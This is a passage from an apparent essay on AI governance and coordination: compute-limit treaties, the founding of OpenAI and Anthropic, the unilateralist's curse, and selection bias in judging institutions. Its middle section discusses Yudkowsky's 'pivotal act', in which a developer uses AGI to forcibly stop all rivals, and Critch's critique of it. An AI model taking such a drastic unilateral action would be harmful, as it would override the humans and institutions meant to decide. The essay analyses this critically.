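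One of the deals Lifland suggests is a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about four times as many operations as the limit.

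To enforce these limits, members would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips running at half their top speed would take about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not quickly get around the ban with a set small enough to escape monitoring. Better algorithms could make models more capable without more computing power, so the treaty would also restrict some research. Research is much harder to monitor than chips, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce these restrictions.

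Under the draft agreement, monitoring would let each side see whether the other was complying. Countries that joined could get security and access to AI for permitted uses, while those that refused could face sanctions, much as the ozone treaty combined payments with a trade ban. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that it would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, but they think the alternative is worse. Someone who puts the risk of extinction far below the 10 per cent they discuss could reasonably disagree.

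### Cartels, inspections and outsiders

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that joint limits would let a few American companies write the rules for everyone. Huamani and Chan quote his complaint about "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest in the matter because Cohere is a smaller competitor, but his objection doesn't depend on his motives. The leading companies spend heavily to outdo one another, and an agreement to spend less could raise their profits even if AI were perfectly safe, so officials could not tell from a company's support for the agreement whether it wanted safety or money.

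A limit set by law would answer much of this objection. The companies would not need a waiver, because they would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with one another. Smaller companies and customers could also argue about the rule in public. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, companies like Cohere could use the time to catch up. A licensing system that only the largest companies could afford would make it harder for them to catch up.

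Weak verification is a problem for both companies and countries, but how good verification has to be depends on how much the two sides already trust each other. Suppose two countries play the stag hunt from the five-firm example, and each should be careful only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the other will be. If one country starts out 50 per cent sure, inspectors who would discover a secret programme more than one time in three are good enough, because its confidence rises above 60 per cent when they find nothing. If it starts out only 20 per cent sure, the inspectors must be able to discover a secret programme more than five times in six. Rivals therefore need much better inspections than friends do, and they are less willing to let inspectors in.

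Inspections also have to continue. In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. A 1987 treaty on those missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, but the inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019.

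If an agreement takes effect only when every country capable of building dangerous AI has joined, no member is at risk from an outsider, but any one country can block it by refusing. A lower threshold is easier to reach but leaves countries outside the agreement free to continue development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

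They expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else, and propose that the coalition disrupt dangerous projects if persuasion and sanctions fail. A government that did not believe in the danger could see that as aggression. Reaching an agreement also gets harder with time, because better algorithms and wider access to chips let more countries build capable models. An agreement that needs two governments today might need ten in a few years.

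## Acting alone because institutions are expected to fail

Companies and countries can agree to slow down only if enough of them believe that the others will join. Some people who thought such an agreement was hopeless acted without one. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started companies to build a technology they considered dangerous, and Yudkowsky has argued that the first developer of a powerful enough AI would have to stop all the others by itself. It is sensible not to wait for help that will never come, but expecting institutions to fail is a much better reason to refuse to build a dangerous technology than to build it.

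### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory, the year before. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange, along with other messages from Musk's lawsuit and from OpenAI's public replies to him. Each side had an interest in which messages came out, but the senders were not writing for the public.

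Altman gave no reasons for his pessimism. He promised that the new laboratory would support all regulation, but a month later he suggested delaying a letter about regulation until the laboratory was running. He also proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what that meant in unclear cases.

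Musk's distrust centred on DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Readers of the emails have asked what Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, did to earn this reputation. One guessed that OpenAI's founders were simply worried about Google owning the only serious contender.

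OpenAI's launch in December 2015 immediately set off a contest for staff. That day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes this as a sign that DeepMind did not welcome the competition. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

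Computers cost far more than salaries. While OpenAI was a nonprofit, Musk gave it under $45 million and its other backers gave over $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). In July 2017, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wanted to go from 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware. Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI had no chance against Google without billions of dollars a year. Three months later, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in.

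These steps followed from the original aim. If the aim is for someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, a laboratory that falls behind Google has failed, however careful it is. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, told Musk in 2018 that a laboratory that published its research but could not compete might make things worse, because Google could freely copy its ideas.

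The founders did see the danger of a race. One of them, Greg Brockman, wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The draft of OpenAI's Charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 included a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values and came close to AGI first. The promise would typically take effect when such a project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would have to trust a rival before the promise applied, and its founders had started OpenAI because they did not trust the leading one. OpenAI still competes with all of its main rivals.

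Distrust also spread inside the organisation. In September 2017, during talks about a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in an email that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI. They pointed out that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk feared Hassabis might create, so it made no sense to build a structure that could make Musk the dictator. In the same email they told Altman they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk ended the talks that day, left the board five months later and eventually founded a rival company.

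In the founders' defence, Google would have gone on developing AI without them, and having one dominant developer is dangerous too. The founders worried both that one company would control the technology and that competition would make it harder for any company to be careful. Their plan reduced the first danger by adding competition, which made the second worse.

### Anthropic's case for joining the race

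Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so somebody had to work with the most advanced models and also put safety first. This public case was milder than Altman's email because it did not claim that other developers were untrustworthy. Anthropic conceded that working with the most advanced models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but thought that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the best.

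Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an online discussion of Anthropic's ethics, includes a critic's charge that the company's leaders had led early investors and staff to expect it would release only "second-best" models. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, was among the best available. The charge is hard to check because it concerns private impressions, and Anthropic's 2023 statement contains no promise to stay behind its competitors.

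In *Anthropic*, his notes on that statement, Andy Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it hardly discussed incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all gain by going faster, so a claim that they would resist doing so needed a long defence. Matuschak also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei has since tried to answer this with his "race to the top", and in his November essay he proposed judging the whole strategy by whether the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be without Anthropic.

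Some invented numbers show what passing that test would take. Suppose three developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. If a much more careful fourth developer joins them, with a 2 per cent chance, the total rises to 29 per cent. To offset its own risk, the newcomer has to reduce each of the others' risk from 10 per cent to about 9.4 per cent. That is a modest influence, so Amodei's claim isn't far-fetched. But if the newcomer is no more careful than the rest, it has to reduce their risk to 6.8 per cent each. If the newcomer makes the others hurry, so that their risk rises to 11 per cent each, the total reaches 31 per cent even if the newcomer itself is careful.

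Anthropic's plan also depends on institutions more than founding a company might suggest. The company said in 2023 that if AI proved impossible to make safe, its job would be to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. In that worst case, it expected governments to act on good evidence.

### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

*AGI Ruin* gives governments a much smaller role. Yudkowsky wrote that while only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it to perform a "pivotal act", a single very large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is destroying every GPU. He said he did not advocate this and used it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be.

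He reached this conclusion by ruling out the milder options. Joint restraint by the leading developers would, he thought, only postpone the problem. A developer that built only weak, safe systems would not stop anyone else from building dangerous ones, and using a modest AI to improve public debate would not stop a determined rival. He saw no reason to expect a "weak" pivotal act to exist, because anything powerful enough to stop every rival is powerful enough to be dangerous.

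This argument starts from a prediction about politics. If governments stopped AI progress everywhere, restraint could work and nobody would need a pivotal act, but he did not expect them to do so. The act itself would also depend on weak institutions, because a government that learned of the plan could seize the company first.

Yudkowsky did not think any developer was on course to make an AI that could safely perform a pivotal act. The idea is therefore better understood as a measure of how hard the problem is than as a plan he expected to work. By 2025 he was calling for a treaty. Other people, though, took the pivotal act as a plan.

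### Critch's reply

Andrew Critch said he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepted two of their premises, that AGI could cause human extinction and that one safe project would not stop a later unsafe one. He rejected their conclusion because the company does not have to stop the others on its own. He argued that long before it has AGI, it will probably have surprising new capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

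Critch also argued that having such a plan does harm years before anyone could carry it out. A company that intends to attack its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate an attack, and other organisations will not want to work with it. As the company grows, its staff will begin to suspect one another of disloyalty, and if it ever gets a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use that system before a rival can stop them. Competitors who hear of the plan, perhaps from former employees, will fear for their property and even their safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. OpenAI's founders had no such plan, but their quarrel in 2017 shows that people who unite against a feared rival can easily come to fear one another.

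He thought humanity should have ways to shut down an out-of-control AI, but that AI companies should not be the ones preparing them. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed that many states and companies bring about the necessary change piece by piece, each doing one part. A mistake in one part would then be less likely to ruin everything, and nobody would have to fear that a single group was about to change the world by force.

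Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Critch had given the example of a worldwide network that detects and disables rogue AI, and Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. His objection is fair, because spreading the work among many participants does not remove the need for force. The draft treaty from Yudkowsky's own institute would let a coalition disrupt dangerous projects if persuasion and sanctions failed. But a coalition has to justify force to its members beforehand, and any of them may notice a mistake that a single company would miss.

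One commenter thought Critch was wrong to call the argument a fallacy, because people who favour pivotal acts have considered governments and are "just much more pessimistic" about convincing them. Telling these people that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help, in the commenter's view, if they cannot make the United Nations care. Another commenter suggested that technical and political power can partly replace each other, so a plan with wide political support needs a less powerful AI, which is also easier to make safe. Critch liked this framing, which also turns the dispute into one about how much political support is possible. The attack on Hugging Face bears out his expectation that outsiders would respond to evidence, though governments have so far responded mostly with voluntary measures.

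### The unilateralist's curse

Even a developer with excellent motives might be wrong about whether the moment for a drastic step has come, and the more developers there are, the more likely one of them will be. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value. The unilateralist's curse arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but they judge the step independently, so the most optimistic person's judgment determines whether it is taken.

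If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10 per cent, the chance is 41 per cent for five people and 65 per cent for ten. This is true even if none of them is selfish, reckless or biased towards action.

The error rate depends on how harmful the step is compared with how much people's judgements vary. In the paper's main model, errors follow a bell curve. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person misjudges the step about 16 per cent of the time, and a group of four has about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them takes it. If the harm is three times as large, each person errs about 0.1 per cent of the time, and the chance that anyone in a group of five takes the step is below 1 per cent. So the curse is weak when a step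 is obviously terrible. Experts' estimates of the danger from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty, so some of them must be making very large errors.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other landowners could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

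Joseph Rotblat's case is closer to AI. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and this started the British project. He came to believe he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project. Like OpenAI's founders, he had helped start a dangerous project because he expected someone worse to finish first.

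### When deferring to others helps

The simplest remedy is for everyone to share what they know before anyone acts. This fails if they cannot find one another, if sharing the information is itself dangerous, or if they still disagree afterward. AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best evidence secret.

People can partly correct for the curse without talking. My decision to take a step matters only if everyone else declines, so I should decide as though they have. Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each of five people judges such things correctly nine times in ten. Someone who thinks the step is good can be 90 per cent confident. But if the other four have independently judged it harmful, the chance that it is good falls to about 1 in 730. In the paper's model, four people who all reason well should each act only if the step looks at least one standard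 deviation better than neutral. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do such calculations reliably. A founder who believes the others are less wise will also be tempted to skip the calculations.

The remaining option is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, or, in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, since height is unrelated to optimism. A vote is better because it also uses everyone's information. The table shows the results for five people who each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a step, whether it is good or harmful.

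| Rule | A harmful step goes ahead | A good step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

When a step needs everyone's consent, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, because whoever is most pessimistic about the step can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. The same applies to a pledge to slow AI that takes effect only if every company signs. People therefore can't avoid the curse just by doing less. A company that is alone in thinking a joint slowdown is a mistake has as much reason to doubt its judgment as one that is alone in thinking a drastic step is wise.

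Voting has weaknesses too. The low figures in the middle row depend on people making their mistakes independently. If all five always erred together, a vote would prevent nothing, and AI companies with similar staff and commercial interests may well make similar mistakes. A vote among those able to take the step also favours enthusiasts, because it leaves out people who could have learned to take it but didn't because they thought it a bad idea. In AI, a vote among the companies would leave out the researchers who refused to join one.

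Deferring to the law works only where a law exists, and if each country follows its own, the most permissive country decides for the world. But people can create a procedure where none exists. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and nobody broke the moratorium before a conference at Asilomar, California, set safety guidelines in February 1975. Pausing was easier for them than it would be for AI companies, because the pause lasted less than a year and hardly any industry yet had money to lose.

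Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their advice. Many reformers and scientists did good by defying everyone around them, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to his colleagues. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the whole idea. One reply is that people remember successful rebels better than failed ones. Another is that past societies demanded so much conformity that some extra defiance was healthy. The more important point for AI is that the world survived all of those rebels' mistakes, so their record cannot show whether defiance is wise when a mistake might be fatal.

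### Building and holding back

Institutions normally limit the damage one overconfident person can do. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that a chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the problem. He thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

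Someone who believes institutions are inadequate expects nobody to catch their mistakes, so they should be slower than other people to take a dangerous step. OpenAI's founders drew the opposite conclusion from the same belief. To justify building AI, they also needed to believe that somebody else would build it regardless, that OpenAI would build it more safely, and that joining the race would not make the others more dangerous. Institutional failure supports only the first of these beliefs.

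Refusing to build, resigning and delaying a model need much less support. If one of the five people in the earlier example decides never to act, the chance that somebody takes a harmful step falls from 41 to 34 per cent. The chance that everybody misses a good step rises only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, since any of the other four can still take it. When many people can act, one person's restraint does little harm even if it is mistaken.

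Refusing alone may not achieve much either. A 34 per cent risk is still very high, and if there are ten people to begin with, one refusal only lowers the risk from 65 to 61 per cent. When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, it delayed public chatbots by months at most. If careful people leave, a company or an industry can also end up in less careful hands, which is the reason Anthropic gives for not pausing alone. That argument is strongest for somebody who has real influence and is hard to replace, but almost everyone in a company can persuade themselves that they fit this description.

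A person who decides that the world needs them to build AI may also become rich and famous, while a person who resigns usually gives up money and influence. Both may be sincere, but the builder has more reason to suspect self-deception. Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb and then resigned. His resignation did not stop the Manhattan Project, and he could not take back what he had told his colleagues in 1939.

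Warning the public falls between deferring to institutions and going around them. An employee who reveals a hidden danger acts alone, and may be wrong, but leaves the decision about what to do to courts, regulators and voters. Someone who thinks these institutions merely lack the facts has a good reason to warn them. Only someone who thinks they would fail even if they knew the facts has a reason to go around them.

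### Pessimism that makes itself true

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The same could be true of his own view that pausing AI development is infeasible. If the heads of the leading companies all say this, governments are less likely to try for a pause, and each company has another reason to prepare for a race.

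The stag hunt from the five-firm example shows how founding a company can have this effect. With two firms, each should be careful if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the other will be. The threshold for each of the other firms rises to 77 per cent with three firms, 84 per cent with four and 88 per cent with five. A founder who enters because the existing firms cannot trust one another therefore raises the trust they all need. If the founder also publicly calls the others dangerous, the firms will trust one another less.

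Pessimism is not always self-fulfilling. In a prisoner's dilemma, firms race whatever they expect of one another, so a pessimistic forecast does not change their behavior. The effect also depends on who hears the forecast. A company is more likely to speed up if it hears that its rivals will not restrain themselves, but a government that hears this may decide to restrain them, which helps to prevent the predicted race.

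Pessimists who act on their forecast also find it hard to learn whether they were right. Altman predicted that nobody could stop the development of AI, then co-founded a company that sped it up. Nobody has stopped it, but this is weak evidence that governments never could have, because the founders' success has made AI much harder to stop. An appeal to governments in 2015 would still probably have achieved little, because few politicians took the subject seriously.

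## How the cases were chosen, and what larger samples show

OpenAI's founders and many of their critics agree that governments will probably fail to control AI in time. Much of the evidence for this forecast is stories about institutions that ignored a known problem. People usually find such stories by looking for failures, and a collection made that way can't show how often institutions fail.

Suppose someone publishes ten accounts of serious problems that experts understood but institutions neglected. If the society had 12 serious problems that experts understood, it failed at 83 per cent of them, but if it had 500, it failed at 2 per cent. The accounts can't show which is true, because they leave out the problems that institutions solved. A small random sample of all the problems would usually distinguish the two cases. Any three drawn from the 12 must include at least one failure, whereas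 three drawn from the 500 would include one only about 6 per cent of the time.

### Selection on the outcome

Choosing cases because they failed or succeeded is called selection on the outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Geddes (1990) showed how badly it can mislead. Many scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies had grown very fast. They noticed that all five governments tightly controlled workers and unions, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

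Geddes scored developing countries for labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia, where specialists had done much to develop the theory, differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for only 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. The earlier studies had left out slow-growing countries, which had repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

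Explanations of failure can go wrong in the same way. In Yudkowsky's examples, decision-makers gain little by deciding well. But vaccine makers also had poor incentives in 2020, until government contracts improved them. If poor incentives are as common among solved problems as among unsolved ones, they don't explain why some problems go unsolved.

Yudkowsky also dropped the example of catheter infections because, according to Alexander's *Book Review*, he did not want to focus on a partly solved problem. That is reasonable in a book that explains how systems break, but it leaves readers with only the problems that were still unsolved in 2017. His replacement example, infant nutrition, was partly solved within a year.

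The year a study ends can have the same effect. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that inflation would fade as competing groups learned that nobody could gain from it. His study of Chile ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation under a conservative government, and inflation then rose again. Anyone who judges the response to the AI incidents of 2026 in December 2026 runs a similar risk, whether the verdict is hopeful or gloomy.

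Lists of ignored warnings also tend to leave out false alarms. In *Warnings* (2017), the former White House official Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy looked back at disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima meltdowns and Bernard Madoff's fraud. For each, they found an expert who had seen it coming, and they listed the traits these experts shared. They then looked for people with the same traits who were warning of future disasters, and profiled several, including Yudkowsky. But people who raise false alarms can also be expert, data-driven and persistent. If 20 people with these traits were right and 380 were wrong, for example, the traits would identify a true warning only one time in 20. Finding the real proportion would require collecting warnings first and checking later which came true.

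Lists of successes have the opposite bias. As in Alexander's joke, an investment guide based only on rich investors will always recommend buying shares. People who want an AI treaty likewise cite the Montreal Protocol and the reform of American nuclear plants because both succeeded.

Adding a few contrasting cases helps, but it may not be enough. The sociologist Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by military threats from abroad, and included some countries without revolutions to check other parts of her theory. Geddes tested the military claim using Latin American countries that had the kind of villages and landowners the theory requires. Of the eight serious military defeats she found, one was followed by a revolution within 20 years. Two other revolutions occurred without a recent defeat. She did not consider this a final refutation, since her countries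 were not a random sample either. She also valued case studies for showing how events unfold and suggesting causes, as long as researchers then test those causes on other cases.

### What 224 studies found about treaties

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a much larger test in 2022. They looked for every study that had measured the effects of a treaty between more than two countries. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 suitable studies, about 82 of which had enough detail to be combined statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

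Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Some may have done harm, since the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was a means of enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by a few countries also seemed to do better than those negotiated by hundreds.

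Nobody picked these treaties for having failed, but the sample has other biases. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and the review could include a treaty only if someone had chosen to measure its effects and had the data to do so. Poirier and Hoffman also say that some treaties were too poorly studied to show a benefit, which doesn't mean they had none.

Countries also choose which treaties to join. If those that sign were going to comply anyway, a treaty will look more effective than it is. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), part of a dispute about this problem, argues that a treaty can attract countries already inclined to comply and still change what they do. Human rights treaties may instead look less effective than they are, because a repressive government can sign them for diplomatic credit and expect no penalty for violating them.

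For AI, the result on enforcement is more useful than the discouraging average. It fits the contrast between the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols, and it suggests that inspections will achieve little if companies or countries caught breaking the rules face no penalties. But negotiators may be able to agree on penalties only when countries already intend to comply, so adding penalties to a weak treaty might help less than the comparison implies.

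### Fisheries, forests and canals

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed shared resources, such as fisheries and forests, for a very long time. Until the 1980s, many scholars thought that people who share such resources could not organise themselves to protect them, and recommended that governments or private owners take over. Ostrom disagreed, and proposed eight principles that seemed to explain how these communities had managed it, including clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that suit local conditions, and penalties that start small and grow with the offence.

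Because Ostrom derived the principles from long-lived successes, they needed testing on failures. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) gathered 91 studies and coded 77 cases, including many in which management had broken down. Of the 42 communities that monitored the resource and its users, 32 succeeded, compared with 3 of the 21 that did no such monitoring. Whom the monitors answered to mattered even more. Where they were users or accountable to users, 27 of 28 communities succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 where they were neither.

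Baggio, Barnett and colleagues recoded 69 of these cases in *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016). They used a stricter definition of success, which required no serious conflict as well as a healthy resource, and split the principles into 11 parts. The 39 successful communities had an average of 8.7 parts and the 30 unsuccessful ones had 4.3. Every community with at least ten parts succeeded.

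Of the 69 communities, 39 (57 per cent) succeeded, but that share depends on which communities researchers chose to visit and write about, so it is not a general success rate. Cox and colleagues searched academic databases, a specialist library at Ostrom's own university and the references in the studies they found. A community that gave up after a year is unlikely to appear in any of these, and Delgado Serrano and co-authors (2017) point out that earlier reviews had paid little attention to young institutions. Only 27 of the 69 cases have complete records. Researchers who already know that a village succeeded may also look harder for the rules that are supposed to explain its success.

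These biases do less damage to the comparison between successes and failures. The finding about monitors agrees with the Gujarat experiment on auditors. Ostrom's successful monitors answered to the whole group of users, who would all lose if one of them cheated. This suggests that AI companies in the White House accord could make their auditors answer to all the companies jointly.

### Does medicine take 17 years?

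Researchers often say that a medical finding takes 17 years to reach patients. If that figure were reliable, it would measure institutional slowness better than the story of Omegaven does, because it averages over many treatments. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, traced it to a 2000 paper by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, which averaged results from earlier studies that had defined adoption in different ways. Balas and Boren also estimated that, across nine areas of medicine, the share of patients receiving a recommended treatment rose by 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a treatment would take 15.6 years to reach half of them.

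The estimate depends on the endpoint chosen. At the same pace, reaching 80 per cent of patients would take 25 years. Two other well-known estimates also came to 17 years, but *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that all three measured different, though overlapping, parts of the process. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Other estimates range from a median of 8 years between a trial's publication and its use in a guideline to an average of 28 years between the enabling research and a drug's arrival on the market.

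Samples of medical findings can be biased too. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, plan to follow 159 articles about anaemia drugs for kidney patients, but they chose articles that had already contributed to a guideline, which they acknowledge is not typical. Suppose half of all useful findings reach doctors after ten years and the other half never do. A study of the first half would report a ten-year delay and miss the greater failure. But a study limited to findings that proved correct would miss the benefit of caution, which keeps doctors from adopting some harmful treatments.

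The average is a poor guide to how long medicine takes in an emergency. In June 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years, and the first one took less than a year. Medicine is often slow, but how slow depends on how much people are willing to give up for speed.

### Technologies that societies did without

Some researchers have looked for counterexamples to the belief that somebody will always build a profitable technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected cases in which people had strong reasons to develop a technology but held back. Its founder, Katja Grace, listed several examples in "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" (2022), including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the proposal for a framework convention on AI, made a similar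 argument in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the history of technological restraint.

One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something "always" happens, and these lists contain several. The lists can't show how often restraint works, because their compilers looked for examples of it. They may leave out many cases, since a technology that nobody built leaves few traces. They may also include false ones, because people may have skipped a technology only because it was less useful than it sounded, and a country that seems to hold back may be working in secret. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

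For nuclear weapons, we can roughly count how many countries considered building them and how many did. By most counts, about 30 countries have explored building them and ten have done so. Restraint has been much more common than many people expected in the 1960s. But nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so this much restraint would not be enough if it took only one of them to cause a catastrophe.

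The Nintil essay against Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" collects counterexamples of another kind, in which people escape traps that should hold them according to game theory. In the first, someone in Alexander's country of compulsory electric shocks could criticise the rule over dinner with relatives, who would be unwilling to kill one of their own. The family would then have common knowledge that they all hated the rule, and private conversations could spread the criticism until nobody enforced the rule. The essay also argues that real people often cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, and that one-off dilemmas are rare. Its business examples include the makers of cathode-ray tubes for old televisions, who formed a cartel to shrink their dying industry in an orderly way.

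These examples usefully balance Alexander's, but they were chosen because people cooperated in them. The tube makers also show that cooperation can harm everyone else, since the European Commission fined several companies a total of €1.47 billion in 2012 for running such cartels. The essay's best argument is the one from repetition, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's "first critical try".

### Three replies from the pessimist

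Even if the samples are biased, a single failure with AI may be catastrophic. That doesn't make failure at any particular moment more likely, but it matters most if there are many such moments. A society that fails at only 2 per cent of its problems, like the one with 500 problems in the opening example, has a 36 per cent chance of passing 50 independent tests in a row. If every powerful new model is a test, a low failure rate is not very reassuring. This calculation assumes that passing one test doesn't help with the next. A safety method that kept working, or an agreement that ended the series of tests, would greatly improve the odds.

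Pessimists also argue that the overall failure rate matters less than whether AI resembles the failures. They are right that a forecast should use the details of the case, but a resemblance to the failures means little until someone has checked how often the successes share the same features. In the society with 500 problems, suppose powerful opponents of reform were present in nine of the ten failures. If they were also present in half of the 490 successes, their presence raises the chance of failure from 2 per cent to only 3.5 per cent. If they were present in a tenth of the successes, it raises the chance to about 16 per cent. Yudkowsky's book gives, at best, the proportion of failures with such opponents, but the forecast also depends on the proportion of successes with them.

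People can also disagree about which problems belong in the comparison. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that disputes about such bias often stall on this question. A pessimist may want to compare AI only with global dangers that powerful industries created, while an optimist may include every hazard that governments have regulated. The choice is defensible only if people make it before they know which group has the higher failure rate.

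Institutions that miss easy problems will not necessarily miss hard ones, because they don't try equally hard at everything. In 2020 the American government did better with vaccines than with the easier task of testing. The infants who needed Omegaven were few and their illness was obscure, so their case is weak evidence about how institutions will handle a danger that presidents discuss at summits. Climate change is better evidence for pessimism. Governments have discussed it at summits for more than thirty years, and world emissions are still far higher than in 1990.

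### AI beside nine other cases

The table compares AI with nine earlier cases. The last column shows whether society could survive the first serious failure. It covers society rather than individuals because people died in several of the cases.

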